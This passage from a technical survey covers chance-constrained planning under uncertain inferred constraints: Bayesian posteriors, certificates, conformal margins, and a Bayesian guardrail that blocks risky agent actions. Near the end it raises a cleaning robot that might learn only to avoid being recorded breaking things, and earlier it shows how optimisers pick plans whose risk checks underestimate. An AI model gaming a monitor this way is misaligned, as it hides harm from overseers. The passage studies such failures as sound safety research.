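Setting the cost of every unsafe trajectory to zero would give an agent partway through a high-cost safe trajectory an incentive to break the constraint, because doing so would remove that trajectory's cost from the total. The new formulation therefore lets the planner leave out high-cost safe trajectories too, although these then no longer count towards the required probability of safety. For a given price λ, the policy's score is in effect λ − c for a safe trajectory with cost c, or zero if c exceeds λ, and always zero for an unsafe trajectory, so breaking the constraint never improves the score.

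To apply this rule, the agent has to remember how much cost it has accumulated. In the experiments, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target within 15 steps, without touching an obstacle, with probability 0.6, and the cost was the sum of its speeds. Tracking this cost multiplied a grid of 2,500 positions by 225 cost levels.

| Environment | Standard policy: failed runs / successful runs | Safe-only policy: failed runs / successful runs |
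|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 / 16.38 | 6.85 / 16.23 |
| Obstacle with a slit | 0.68 / 16.23 | 6.75 / 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 / 13.30 | 6.83 / 12.63 |
| Balls | 0.73 / 9.21 | 4.10 / 7.04 |

Under the standard policy, failed runs had almost no cost because most of those vehicles stayed near the start. Under the new policy, failed runs had higher costs because the vehicle took risky shortcuts, such as the slit, and sometimes hit something. Its successful runs had costs 1 to 24 per cent lower than the standard policy's. Averaged over all runs, the new policy had a higher cost in every environment, which is acceptable only if the cost of a failed run is irrelevant.

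The formulation extends to a posterior in the same way as before. If q is the total weight of the hypotheses flagged by the end of the episode, the policy earns (1 − q) max(0, λ − c). An agent that has broken only an improbable rule therefore still has most of its reward at stake. But once every hypothesis is flagged, it earns nothing no matter what it does next. The new formulation removes the incentive to fail on purpose, but it gives an agent no reason to limit further damage after an accidental failure.

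### Learning from sampled episodes

Dynamic programming requires known transition probabilities and a state space small enough to list. A robot with dozens of joints has neither, so it has to learn a policy from simulated episodes. Schmid and colleagues tried this in their four environments, with training times between 91 and 132 minutes. In three of the four, the learned policy's successful runs had higher costs than the dynamic programming policy's. In the environment with a slit, the learned policy never found the shortcut.

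Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters θ of a policy π_θ, typically the weights of a neural network, in the direction that improves an average over episodes. For the probability that an entire episode is safe, that direction is

∇P(safe) = E[ 1[every step is safe] Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ].

The learner estimates the gradient by running the policy many times, then makes the actions in the safe episodes more probable. It does not need the transition probabilities, since these do not depend on θ. Mestres and colleagues derive a general version of this formula and credit the case of a safety indicator to a 2024 paper by Chen, Subramanian and Paternain.

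Their algorithm combines this gradient with an ordinary method for increasing reward. At each update, the ordinary method proposes a step, and the algorithm checks it against a condition on the estimated constraint. If the step fails, the algorithm takes the nearest one that passes. The condition lets a safe policy approach the limit only gradually and pushes an unsafe policy back towards it. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the errors in the estimates bound how far the policy exceeds its limit during training.

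In their experiments, however, the safety indicator tended to stall learning, possibly because it gives only one bit of information at the end of a long episode. They therefore used a cost at every step. In its basic form, an unsafe step in an episode of T steps costs 1 − δ/T and a safe step costs −δ/T. Requiring the expected total to be at most zero limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ. By the union bound, this also limits the probability of a violation to δ, but the requirement can be much stricter than a direct limit on that probability. For the humanoid robot, δ was 0.1 and an episode had 500 steps. If a typical violation lasts one second, or 50 steps, the requirement allows a violation in only 0.2 per cent of episodes.

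A Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone learned to fly between changing targets while avoiding moving obstacles. The squatting robot had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres above the floor, and the crawling robot had to keep its base and head below 0.2 metres. The drone had to stay 0.1 metres from obstacles and from the edge of the arena, with δ = 0.05. Training used 2,048 to 8,192 simulated robots in parallel, and the policies ran on the real machines without further training.

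In simulation, the humanoid broke its constraints in far fewer episodes than when trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm without a safety limit. When squatting, it was also safer than with two established constrained-learning methods. PPO with a suitable penalty for unsafe states did about as well, but the right size varied by task and was hard to know in advance. For the drone, larger penalties made PPO's training unstable. The real drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside the arena.

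These results show that the method is practical, but not that the violation probability is below δ. The paper reports violation rates only as training curves, averaged over five runs. The proof also requires more episodes per update than the experiments used. The experiments discounted later costs by a factor of 0.99 per step, which weakens the link between the total cost and the violation probability. The paper's formula for the corrected limit gives about 3 for the humanoid's 500 steps, which is above 1 and therefore does not constrain the probability.

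### Certificates that cover every policy

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) obtains a proper guarantee for smaller problems. Each step has a known safety cost, and the discounted total may exceed a budget d with probability at most δ. Lu and Yi add the remaining budget to the state, which shrinks with each cost and is negative once the agent has broken the constraint. A flag is the special case in which a single forbidden step uses up the whole budget. To keep the number of states finite, they round the budget down and the costs up, so rounding can only overstate the risk.

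The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. It draws n samples for each state-action pair and forms a set of transition probabilities consistent with those samples. It then calculates the violation probability backwards from the last step, always using the member of each set that makes a violation most likely. If the sets contain the true probabilities, the result is an upper bound on the true violation probability, which Lu and Yi call a certificate.

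The certificate is valid for all the policies under consideration at once, because it depends only on whether the estimated transition probabilities are good enough. The planner can therefore use the same data to choose a policy and to certify it. This avoids the problem with the inspection robot described earlier, which passed every test that its planner had used to design it. Lu and Yi prove that the number of samples required is roughly proportional to

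|S| |A| [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ],

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor, ε is here the permitted loss of reward, and ρ is the safety margin of the policy used for comparison. Halving the margin quadruples the second term. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The theorem assumes that each action has a limited number of possible outcomes and that a solver can find the best certified policy, which may itself be a hard problem.

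The test case was a battery in a simulated power network with 14 connection points, where the total line overload could exceed its budget with probability at most 0.15. With 1,500 samples per state-action pair, the method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best permitted policy in all 60. A comparison method instead limited the expected overload, strictly enough to imply the chance constraint by Markov's inequality. It returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. With a million, its average reward was 4.455, compared with 4.464 for the certified policy. The certificates therefore greatly reduced the data needed here but increased the reward by only 0.2 per cent.

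Lu and Yi also describe a version that learns directly from trajectories. It tests the finished policy on new episodes and accepts it only if the estimated violation probability is at most δ − ρ/2. Otherwise it returns "unresolved". With one constraint, a margin of ρ = 0.02 and 99 per cent confidence, the test takes about 26,500 episodes.

### Training with a constraint drawn from the posterior

Both papers treat the constraint as known. Their methods can be adapted to a posterior, although neither paper tests this. The simplest way is to draw a hypothesis from the posterior at the start of each training episode, hide it from the policy, and score the episode against it, as in the simulation described earlier. The probability that an episode is safe is then 1 − Σ_i w_i V_i(π). The gradient formula still holds because the hidden constraint is an unobserved part of the initial state.

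Scoring an episode against only one hypothesis wastes information. A rule with weight 0.01 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a batch of 100 episodes. If the list of hypotheses is short enough, the learner can check each trajectory against all of them and replace the indicator with 1 − Σ_i w_i f_{i,T}, which has the same average and lower variance. This also gives partial credit to a trajectory that breaks only improbable rules, which may help with the sparse signal that stalled learning for Mestres and colleagues.

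Their cost per step is a poor choice under a posterior. Averaged over the hypotheses, it becomes p(s) − δ/T, which, like the mean constraint, ignores which states the same hypothesis forbids. Flags avoid this if each step costs the weight of the hypotheses it newly flags. The costs then add up to exactly Σ_i w_i f_{i,T}, and the learner receives the signal when the agent enters the doubtful area, not at the end of the episode.

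The policy also needs the flags as inputs. Without them it can still satisfy the limit, but it cannot adapt to what it has already done. A neural network can take the K flags as K extra inputs, so it does not need a separate table for each of the 2^K patterns. However, training is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

Adapting the certificates is more direct, because Lu and Yi already allow several constraints, each with its own budget. Treating each hypothesis as a separate constraint gives an upper bound on every V_i(π), and the planner can require the weighted sum of these bounds to be at most δ. The table of states grows with each budget tracked, so this is practical only for a few hypotheses or for nested ones. The resulting confidence level covers errors in the estimated transition probabilities but not in the posterior weights.

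## What the guarantee means when the posterior is wrong

Every planner described so far takes the posterior weights as given. If the weights are wrong, a policy can meet the limit Σ w_i V_i(π) ≤ δ and still break the true constraint at a rate far above δ. How much protection remains depends on which assumption behind the weights has failed.

### What a correct posterior guarantees

Suppose that in each of a long series of households, the true constraint is drawn at random from the agent's prior, and the demonstrations D are drawn from the agent's likelihood for that constraint. The agent computes its weights w_i(D) and picks a policy π_D whose violation probability, averaged with these weights, is at most δ. If no policy qualifies, it stays idle and violates no constraint. If the agent runs one episode per household, it violates the true constraint in at most a fraction δ of households in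 the long run.

To prove this, sum over all constraints and all possible demonstrations:

P(violation) = Σ_i P(C_i) Σ_D P(D | C_i) V_i(π_D).

By Bayes' rule, P(C_i) P(D | C_i) = P(D) w_i(D), so

P(violation) = Σ_D P(D) [ Σ_i w_i(D) V_i(π_D) ] ≤ Σ_D P(D) δ = δ.

The sum in brackets is the averaged violation probability of the policy the agent chose after seeing D, which is at most δ because the agent only chooses policies that meet this bound. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses among these policies, so it also covers an optimiser that searches through millions of them. Replacing V_i with 1[V_i > ε] in the proof shows that the two-level guarantee fails in at most a share η of households.

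### One fixed constraint

This average is taken over many households, so it can differ from the risk in any one of them. In the 100-corridor example, if the prior is uniform, the demonstrations reveal nothing, and the robot's shortest route always uses corridor 37, the stated risk is 1 per cent. That figure is correct across households, but the robot never breaks the rule in 99 out of 100 households and breaks it in every episode in the other one. The limit does not protect that household's owner, and neither would more demonstrations of the same uninformative kind.

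Write R_i for the probability of a violation when C_i is true, averaged over the demonstrations the expert might give. The result above states that Σ_i P(C_i) R_i ≤ δ, and since no term is negative,

R_i ≤ δ / P(C_i).

With δ = 5 per cent, a true constraint is broken at most 10 per cent of the time if its prior probability was 50 per cent, and at most 25 per cent of the time if it was 20 per cent. If the prior probability was 5 per cent or less, the bound is 100 per cent or more and there is no guarantee, so owners with unusual rules bear most of the risk.

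### When the prior decides

If the demonstrations are equally probable under every hypothesis, the likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule and each posterior weight w_i equals the prior P(C_i). For example, if no expert had any reason to use a side door, the demonstrations give no evidence about whether it is banned. Under a 5 per cent limit on the probability of a violation, the robot will then use the door if its designer gave the ban a prior probability of 1 per cent, but refuse if the designer chose 10 per cent.

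The prior matters even more under the maximum-entropy likelihood, which favours restrictive hypotheses. If the prior treats bans on different places as independent, the probability that a place is forbidden falls only when an expert visits it, and then it falls to zero. When experts stay away, the probability rises or stays the same. So a planner with a prior of 10 per cent for every place and a limit of 5 per cent will never choose a path through a place that the experts did not visit, however many demonstrations it receives. With a prior of 1 per cent, it may cross up to five such places, provided the demonstrations have not raised their probabilities.

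The damage from a wrong prior has a simple bound. Let q_i be the real frequency of C_i among households, and suppose that no q_i is more than k times the prior P(C_i). Then the real violation rate is

Σ_i q_i R_i ≤ k Σ_i P(C_i) R_i ≤ kδ.

If 10 per cent of owners forbid the side door and the prior was 2 per cent, k is at least 5, so a nominal limit of 5 per cent guarantees a limit of 25 per cent at best. A designer who is unsure of the prior can compute a plan's risk under several reasonable priors and require the limit to hold for all of them. This is more cautious, and where the demonstrations provide no evidence, the most pessimistic prior determines the result.

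### Errors in the model of the demonstrator

The likelihood describes how experts behave under each constraint, but real experts may behave differently, for example by making mistakes. A small change to the likelihood to allow for mistakes can move the posterior from one extreme to the other. Suppose a rule forbids the short route, and an expert who knows the rule takes the medium route 19 times and the short route once, in a careless moment. Under the strict likelihood, the ban then has probability zero. An alternative model lets experts ignore the rule on 5 per cent of trips. With the earlier values of 6 for the short route and 3 for the medium one, and even prior odds, the same 20 trips favour the ban by about 30 million to one, because an expert who was free to use the short route would have taken it on two trips out of three.

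Mistakes can also make the agent too cautious. If an action sequence would have earned more reward than the expert's, the method of Zhang and colleagues treats it as evidence of a ban. They prove that such a sequence must break the constraint if the expert is globally optimal and the comparison includes the best permitted continuation. But if the expert overlooked a better permitted option, the method marks permitted states as forbidden. They do not expect the assumptions to hold exactly, and use the comparison as an approximate way to select examples.

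A wrong reward has similar effects. Liu and colleagues point out that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and that most methods remove the ambiguity by assuming the reward is known. Suppose the short route has a 2 per cent prior probability of being forbidden and the expert takes the medium route twice. If the agent gives the short route its correct value of 6, the posterior probability of a ban is 15.5 per cent. If the agent wrongly believes that experts dislike the short route and gives it a value of 0.5, the posterior probability is 2.7 per cent, because dislike would also explain the detour. A limit of 5 per cent forbids the short route in the first case and allows it in the second.

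Some constraints, such as a ban on using the side door, never affected the expert's choices. Even if the likelihood is correct, the prior determines the posterior probability of such a constraint.

Collecting more demonstrations does not correct a wrong likelihood. If the model overstates the probability of each demonstration by 20 per cent under one hypothesis but not under another, the odds between the two are wrong by a factor of 1.2 after one demonstration and 1.2^20 ≈ 38 after twenty independent ones. The posterior concentrates, possibly on the wrong hypothesis. The bound kδ still applies if k is now the largest factor by which the model understates the probability of any combination of constraint and demonstrations, but that k can grow exponentially with the number of demonstrations.

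### A true constraint outside the list

Posterior weights add up to 1 even if every hypothesis is false. For example, an owner might forbid carrying wet laundry across a rug, while the robot's hypotheses only cover which places are forbidden. When the owner walks across the rug empty-handed, the robot eliminates every hypothesis that forbids the rug. It then computes zero risk for crossing the rug with wet laundry and breaks the rule every laundry day. The robot arm that hit a second box failed in a similar way, because its model contained only one box.

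As a precaution, the designer can reserve a weight w_0 for the possibility that none of the listed hypotheses is true, and count every plan as a violation in that case. With δ = 5 per cent and w_0 = 2 per cent, the listed hypotheses can then contribute at most 3 percentage points to the violation probability. The designer has to choose w_0, because an unspecified rule doesn't define a likelihood for the demonstrations, so Bayes' rule cannot update w_0. If w_0 exceeds δ, no plan satisfies the chance constraint.

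A poor fit can show that something is missing, as it did after the arm's collision, but a good fit is much weaker evidence that nothing is missing. The owner's walk across the rug, for example, fits well with the hypothesis that the rug is permitted.

A richer class of hypotheses reduces this problem, but more hypotheses then fit the data equally well, so the prior has more influence. For example, the Gaussian process could represent shapes that the boxes could not, but it left large areas undecided.

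### Approximate posteriors

Even with the right prior and likelihood, a planner usually cannot compute the posterior exactly. Jaiswal and colleagues compare two approximations in a small example with two uncertain coefficients, ξ_1 and ξ_2. A decision (x_1, x_2) is acceptable if ξ_1 x_1 + ξ_2 x_2 ≤ 1 with probability at least 90 per cent. Sampling from the posterior gives a ragged, non-convex set of acceptable decisions, which is hard to optimise over. Variational Bayes replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, here one in which the two coefficients are independent. This makes the set smooth and convex, but it can include decisions that the exact posterior rules out.

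The size of the error depends on the neglected correlation. For decisions with x_1 = x_2 that the approximation only just accepts, the exact risk is 11.2 per cent when the correlation is 0.1, the largest value in their example. If the correlation were 0.9, the risk would be 34 per cent. The approximation would still give 10 per cent because, like the mean constraint in the hallway, it ignores the correlations.

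### Why optimisers find underestimated risks

A test on sampled hypotheses becomes less reliable as more plans are tried, and an optimiser tries many. Suppose a planner accepts any plan that violates at most five of 100 sampled hypotheses. A plan with a true risk of 10 per cent, twice the limit, has a 5.8 per cent chance of passing. But if the planner tries 100 such plans, each tested on a new sample, there is a 99.7 per cent chance that at least one passes. If these plans have higher reward than the safe ones, the planner will almost certainly choose one of them.

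Risky plans often earn more because they take shortcuts that safe plans avoid. An optimiser that maximises reward subject to a limit on estimated risk therefore tends to choose plans whose risk is underestimated. Even if the estimates are right on average over all plans, the estimate for the chosen plan can be much too low. This doesn't happen when the posterior is exact and the model is true, because there are no errors for the optimiser to select and the proof above covers any method of selection.

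Testing the chosen plan on fresh draws from the posterior removes sampling errors, but not errors in the prior, the likelihood or the list of hypotheses. These remaining errors may be largest where the reward is highest, because people seldom forbid what nobody would want to do, so rules tend to cover tempting places. Suppose a building has 1,000 places, of which 20 are forbidden, and 15 of those 20 are among the building's 50 useful shortcuts. A prior that gives every place a 2 per cent chance of being forbidden is correct on average, but 30 per cent of the shortcuts a planner would look for are forbidden. A better prior would assign a higher probability of a ban to more attractive places.

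Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe a related danger in methods that multiply feasibility scores along a trajectory. A trajectory with a very high reward can look promising even if it includes steps with a score of about 0.5, where the learner cannot tell whether the step is safe. They limit the estimated value of actions in unfamiliar states to roughly that of the closest demonstrated action, so that a high reward alone cannot lead the agent there.

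### Consistency as data accumulate

Defenders of posterior chance constraints can answer some of this with a theorem. Jaiswal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the posterior bound becomes reliable for one fixed truth as the number of observations n grows. If a decision x breaks the true constraint, the probability that the planner accepts it satisfies

P( x is accepted ) ≤ K ε_n² / (1 − δ),

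where K is a constant and ε_n shrinks to zero. The planner accepts x only when hypotheses that permit x have a total weight of at least 1 − δ. All those hypotheses are false, so their expected weight shrinks as data accumulate, and Markov's inequality turns this into a bound on the probability of acceptance.

The three most important conditions are that the prior gives enough probability to the neighbourhood of the true parameter, that the data come from the assumed likelihood, and that some statistical test can distinguish the truth from the alternatives that would change which decisions are safe. Jaiswal and colleagues also prove that the objective value of the planner's best decision approaches that of the best decision under the truth, though only for problems with a single constraint.

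The inequality applies to a decision fixed in advance. If there are finitely many candidates, the union bound extends it to whichever one the optimiser picks. With a continuous choice, such as a car's speed, the optimiser chooses a value at the boundary of what the posterior allows. As the data accumulate, that boundary approaches the true limit, so any amount by which the choice exceeds the limit becomes small, but the probability of exceeding it slightly need not vanish.

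In the example, the manager of a service desk wants the fewest servers that keep the share of customers who have to wait below a target, but doesn't know how often customers arrive or how long serving them takes. In the simulation, 16 customers arrive per unit of time and each server handles one, so the queue is stable only with at least 17 servers. The manager observes up to 2,000 arrival and service times and requires the target to hold with posterior probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9.

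Across 250 repetitions, the chosen number of servers approached the correct one as observations accumulated, and higher required probabilities led to more servers. For this problem, ε_n² is (log n)/n. Variational Bayes and a sampler with 1,000 draws did about equally well, and each took roughly 30 seconds per decision. A sampler with 200 draws took 8 seconds but chose worse staffing levels.

The service desk example suits the theorem because each new customer provides information about both unknown rates. Demonstrations can be far less informative. In the three-route example, suppose the agent knows that the short route is forbidden and gives even odds to a ban on the side route. If the ban exists, the expert always takes the medium route, and the agent needs 11 trips before the probability that the side route is permitted drops below 5 per cent. It needs 28 trips if β is doubled and 81 if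 β is tripled. If the expert is a perfect optimiser, both hypotheses predict the same trips, so no test can distinguish them and the theorem's third condition fails. The theorem also does not cover a wrong likelihood or a missing hypothesis, since it assumes that neither occurs.

### Tests on held-out constraints

A more direct reply is to measure how often the agent's plans break real constraints. The tester needs true constraints that were not used to build the prior or tune the method. For each one, the agent receives demonstrations, computes its posterior and chooses a plan, and the tester checks whether the plan violates the true constraint. If the stated risks are calibrated, the number of violations should be close to the sum of those risks.

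If 200 held-out constraints each have a stated risk of 5 per cent, the expected number of violations is 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. Twenty violations would be strong evidence that the stated risks are too low. Running each plan 1,000 times would not make up for having only a few constraints, because the uncertain constraint is the same in every run of a plan.

The tester should check the plans the optimiser picks, at the limits the user intends to set. A map that classifies 99 per cent of randomly chosen states correctly may still be wrong along an obstacle's boundary, where an efficient path runs. The test constraints should also come from a source other than the agent's own posterior, which supplied them for the loaded quadrotor.

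Calibration is still an average, so an agent that never offends owners with common rules and always offends the 5 per cent with unusual ones passes the test at a stated risk of 5 per cent. The tester can look for such groups by counting violations separately for each kind of household, if there are enough households of each kind. The test is also weak evidence about homes that differ from the ones in the collection.

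### Conformal constraint tightening

Conformal prediction uses no prior. It measures a method's errors on past cases and chooses a margin large enough to cover most of them. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) applies it to a robot with known forbidden areas but only an approximate model of its own motion.

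A planning problem consists of a start, a goal, a time limit and a set of obstacles. The method draws problems at random and finds plans that solve them under the approximate model. It then executes those plans on the real system and records how far the real path deviates from the predicted one. Each problem's score is the largest deviation over all steps and, in principle, over all plans that solve the problem under the model.

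With 100 calibration problems and a required probability of 90 per cent, the margin is the 91st smallest score. If the new problem comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 scores, so it lies within the margin with probability at least 91/101, or 90.1 per cent. The planner enlarges every obstacle and shrinks the goal area by this margin, then solves the new problem with the approximate model. The robot avoids the obstacles and reaches its goal whenever the real path stays within the margin of the predicted one, and none of this requires a prior or a likelihood.

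Taking the worst deviation over all plans also prevents the planner from choosing one whose error is unusually large. Nobody can execute every plan, so Natraj and colleagues use 10 per problem. The theorem does not strictly cover this shortcut, since the planner may later choose a plan that deviates more than any of those 10 would have.

The experiments used a square arena 25 units wide with five circular obstacles at random positions. One system was a simulated car that moved 5, 10, 15 or 20 per cent more slowly than its model predicted. The other was a simulated quadrotor with random disturbances and a neural network as its approximate model. The method was calibrated on 100 problems for each system and tested on 100 new ones at required probabilities from 30 to 90 per cent.

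For both systems, the share of returned plans that succeeded was above the required probability at every level. For the quadrotor, this share rose from about 80 per cent at the lowest level to 100 per cent at the highest, compared with about 55 per cent for a planner that treated the approximate model as correct. However, the planner found a plan less often as the margin grew.

The theorem limits failures as a share of all problems, but a user sees only the plans that the planner returns. If the planner finds a plan for half of the problems, a failure rate of 10 per cent over all problems would allow 20 per cent of the returned plans to fail. The observed success rates show that this did not happen here.

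Natraj and colleagues state that the probability is an average over planning problems and does not apply to each task. If one problem in ten involves an icy floor, the robot could fail on every icy floor and still meet a 90 per cent requirement. An owner whose floor is always icy is in the same position as the owner of the house where corridor 37 is off limits. Conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, instead of assuming a correct prior and likelihood. This is much easier to check, but the guarantee is still an average.

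The approach could be adapted to inferred constraints, although Natraj and colleagues do not attempt this. A company would need perhaps 100 households whose rules it knows. For each household, it would infer the constraint from demonstrations and record the smallest margin that would have kept every plan within the true rules. This could work for an uncertain distance or speed, but it would work badly when the inferred constraint misses a whole forbidden room, since no reasonable margin would cover that.

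### How recent constraint learners treat uncertainty

Most recent methods do not give the planner a posterior. Of the 18 methods in Liu and colleagues' table, only four are labelled Bayesian, variational or confidence-aware. The newer methods follow the same pattern.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* is an exception, since it draws complete constraint functions from its posterior. When the method uses them to choose the next demonstration, it requires the start and goal to be safe with a posterior probability of only 0.55, or 0.3 in one case, far below what would be acceptable as a safety limit. The main results measure classification accuracy. On three constraints for a simulated wheeled vehicle, the method correctly classified 99.6 to 100 per cent of 2,500 random states, compared with 94.9 to 99.1 per cent when demonstrations were requested at random.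 These figures do not measure whether states assigned a 5 per cent risk are forbidden 5 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues' neural network gives each state a single score, which is not a probability. To compare its maps with those of other methods, they mark the highest-scoring 15 per cent of positions as forbidden. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the marked and true forbidden areas (intersection divided by union) averaged 0.71, against 0.43 for the best earlier method. Paths planned with the maps were in forbidden territory for 4 to 9 per cent of time steps. Even a planner that knew the true constraint was there for up to 6 per cent of time steps because its controller cut corners, so errors in what the network learned do not explain all of the violations.

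The 2026 method of Papadopoulos and Vouros uses a classifier to estimate the probability that a state belongs to the distribution of demonstrated states, and treats this probability as a measure of safety. It differs from the probability of a violation because it is low for a harmless corridor that no expert needed and high for a forbidden one that a careless expert often used. Their earlier method, in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025), infers no constraint. It maximises reward while limiting how far the agent's behaviour may diverge from the expert's. The size of that divergence does not measure risk either, and Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that even a small divergence may have serious consequences.

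Only one of these four methods produces violation probabilities, and its main results do not include a test of their calibration. The closest test is still the 2024 experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, which measured calibration for individual trajectories but not for the plans an optimiser would choose at a given limit. Simulated benchmarks could make the missing test fairly easy to run. Each of the walking robots that Zhang and colleagues use has a hidden constraint, such as a position it must not pass. A tester could move that position 200 times and collect new demonstrations each time.

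## Rejecting single actions by their probability of harm

The planners described so far enforce a chance constraint by choosing the trajectory or policy themselves. That doesn't help someone supervising an AI system that makes its own decisions, but the supervisor may be able to check each action before the system carries it out. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail, a separate program that blocks an action if it is too likely to violate an unknown safety specification. The paper calls any such violation "harm". Nobody has to write the specification down, but the guardrail needs data that carry information about harm, and the paper leaves collecting such data to future work.

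### The posterior-predictive rule

Each hypothesis in the paper is a complete theory of how the observations arise, so it covers the dynamics as well as what counts as harm. Let h_i(a) be the probability that action a causes harm in the current situation if hypothesis i is true. As before, w_i is the posterior weight of that hypothesis, which the guardrail updates after every observation. The simplest rule blocks the action if

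Σ_i w_i h_i(a) > δ.

The left-hand side is called the posterior predictive probability of harm. It is the averaged violation probability for one action instead of a whole episode, so this rule is an averaged chance constraint on a single action.

Bengio and colleagues use an imagined committee of experts to explain why they want more than this. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' harm probabilities works like a vote, so the committee can approve a dangerous action if the member with the correct theory is in a minority that predicts harm. Listening only to the most worried member would avoid this, because that member's estimate can't be lower than the correct one, but in a large enough committee somebody will object to almost any action. They therefore look for the most worried member among those whose theories are still plausible, to get an upper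 bound on h_true(a), the probability of harm under the true hypothesis.

### A bound for independent data

The first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that there are finitely or countably many hypotheses, that each predicts a different distribution, and that the true one has positive prior weight. The posterior weight of the true hypothesis then tends to 1 as data accumulate, so after some number N of observations it is larger than every other weight.

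Let k be the hypothesis with the largest product w_i h_i(a). It is the most cautious hypothesis once plausibility is taken into account. After N observations,

w_true h_k(a) ≥ w_k h_k(a) ≥ w_true h_true(a).

The first inequality holds because the true hypothesis has the largest weight, and the second because k has the largest product. Dividing by w_true gives h_k(a) ≥ h_true(a). So if the action is safe enough under hypothesis k, it is also safe enough under the true hypothesis.

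The theorem doesn't give a value for N, so it can't be used to check whether the guardrail has enough data. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for an agent that learns from its own actions, because its observations affect its later actions, which in turn affect what it observes next.

### A bound for dependent data

The second result drops the independence assumption. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight, with the largest first, and keeps the one in position n if

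w_n ≥ α (w_1 + … + w_n).

The guardrail keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all hypotheses ranked at or above it, including itself. It then blocks the action if the probability of harm under any kept hypothesis exceeds δ.

Suppose there are four hypotheses.

| Rank | Weight | Total weight to this rank | Share of that total | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
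| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps the first three hypotheses and the bound is 0.2. The posterior predictive probability is 0.006 + 0.006 + 0.016 + 0.018 = 0.046. If the limit is 0.1, the posterior-predictive rule accepts the action, but the α rule blocks it. The rule for independent data also blocks it because the fourth hypothesis has the largest product, 0.018, which makes the bound 0.9.

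The bound depends heavily on α. At 0.02 or below, the guardrail keeps all four hypotheses and the bound rises to 0.9. At 0.1, it keeps only the first two and the bound falls to 0.02, which is less than the average, so the α rule is not always more cautious than the average. The average gives an improbable hypothesis little weight, while the α rule either treats it as if it were true or ignores it.

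### Why the true hypothesis stays on the list

Let p be the prior weight of the true hypothesis and β the maximum probability that the guarantee fails, which Bengio and colleagues call δ. They prove that if α < βp, the guardrail keeps the true hypothesis at every time step with probability at least 1 − β. Whenever it does, the largest harm probability on its list is at least the true harm probability.

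The proof follows the reciprocal of the truth's posterior weight, 1/w_true. Let f_i(z) be the probability of the next observation z under hypothesis i. By Bayes' rule, observing z changes the reciprocal to

Σ_j w_j f_j(z) / ( w_true f_true(z) ).

The observation comes from the true hypothesis, so the expected value of this expression is its sum over z, weighted by f_true(z). The factor f_true(z) cancels, and the probabilities f_j(z) sum to 1 for each j, which leaves 1/w_true. The reciprocal therefore stays the same on average, though it can fall if the other hypotheses allow observations that the truth rules out. Because it can't rise on average, it is called a supermartingale.

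For example, suppose the truth and one rival each have weight 0.5, and a warning light comes on with probability 0.2 under the truth and 0.8 under the rival. If the light comes on, the truth's weight drops to 0.2 and its reciprocal rises from 2 to 5. If the light stays off, the weight rises to 0.8 and its reciprocal falls to 1.25. The average under the truth is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2, as before.

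By Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale has a probability of at most 1/λ of ever reaching λ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare the supermartingale to a share price. If nobody can expect to profit by holding the share, its price has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever growing tenfold, since otherwise a buyer could expect to profit by waiting to sell at that price. Here the starting value is 1/p, so the probability that the truth's weight ever falls below βp is at most β. As long as the weight is at least βp, it is above α, so the truth passes the ranking test. Any hypothesis with a weight of at least α passes, because the total it is compared with never exceeds 1.

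The guarantee covers every time step and every possible action at once. So, unlike the earlier test with 90 sampled hypotheses, it still holds if the agent looks for an action whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

### The cost of confidence

The guarantee requires the true hypothesis to have a positive prior weight, and it is weak if that weight is small. Suppose the four hypotheses in the table began with equal weights of 0.25. With α = 0.05, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − 0.05/0.25, or 80 per cent. To raise this to 99 per cent, the designer must set α below 0.0025. The guardrail then keeps the fourth hypothesis, and the bound is 0.9.

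The 100 corridors show how restrictive this can be. Each hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.01, so any guarantee requires α to be below 0.01. If the data are uninformative, the guardrail then keeps all 100 hypotheses and closes every corridor, as the cautious rule does. With α = 0.05 it keeps 20 hypotheses, but since the weights are equal, an arbitrary tie-break decides which 20 corridors to close. The posterior-predictive rule with a limit of 5 per cent leaves all 100 corridors open.

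As with any posterior, the guarantee fails if the true hypothesis is missing from the list. In the paper's example, a coin is fair, but the only hypotheses are that it is biased towards heads or equally biased towards tails. The posterior then swings between the two wrong hypotheses forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each.

### Harm and the record of harm

The α rule has a clear advantage when no amount of data can favor the true hypothesis over a false one. Suppose a camera records every time a cleaning robot breaks something. The robot could infer that it must not break things, or that it must not be recorded breaking things. While the camera works, both hypotheses predict the same data, so the ratio of their weights never changes.

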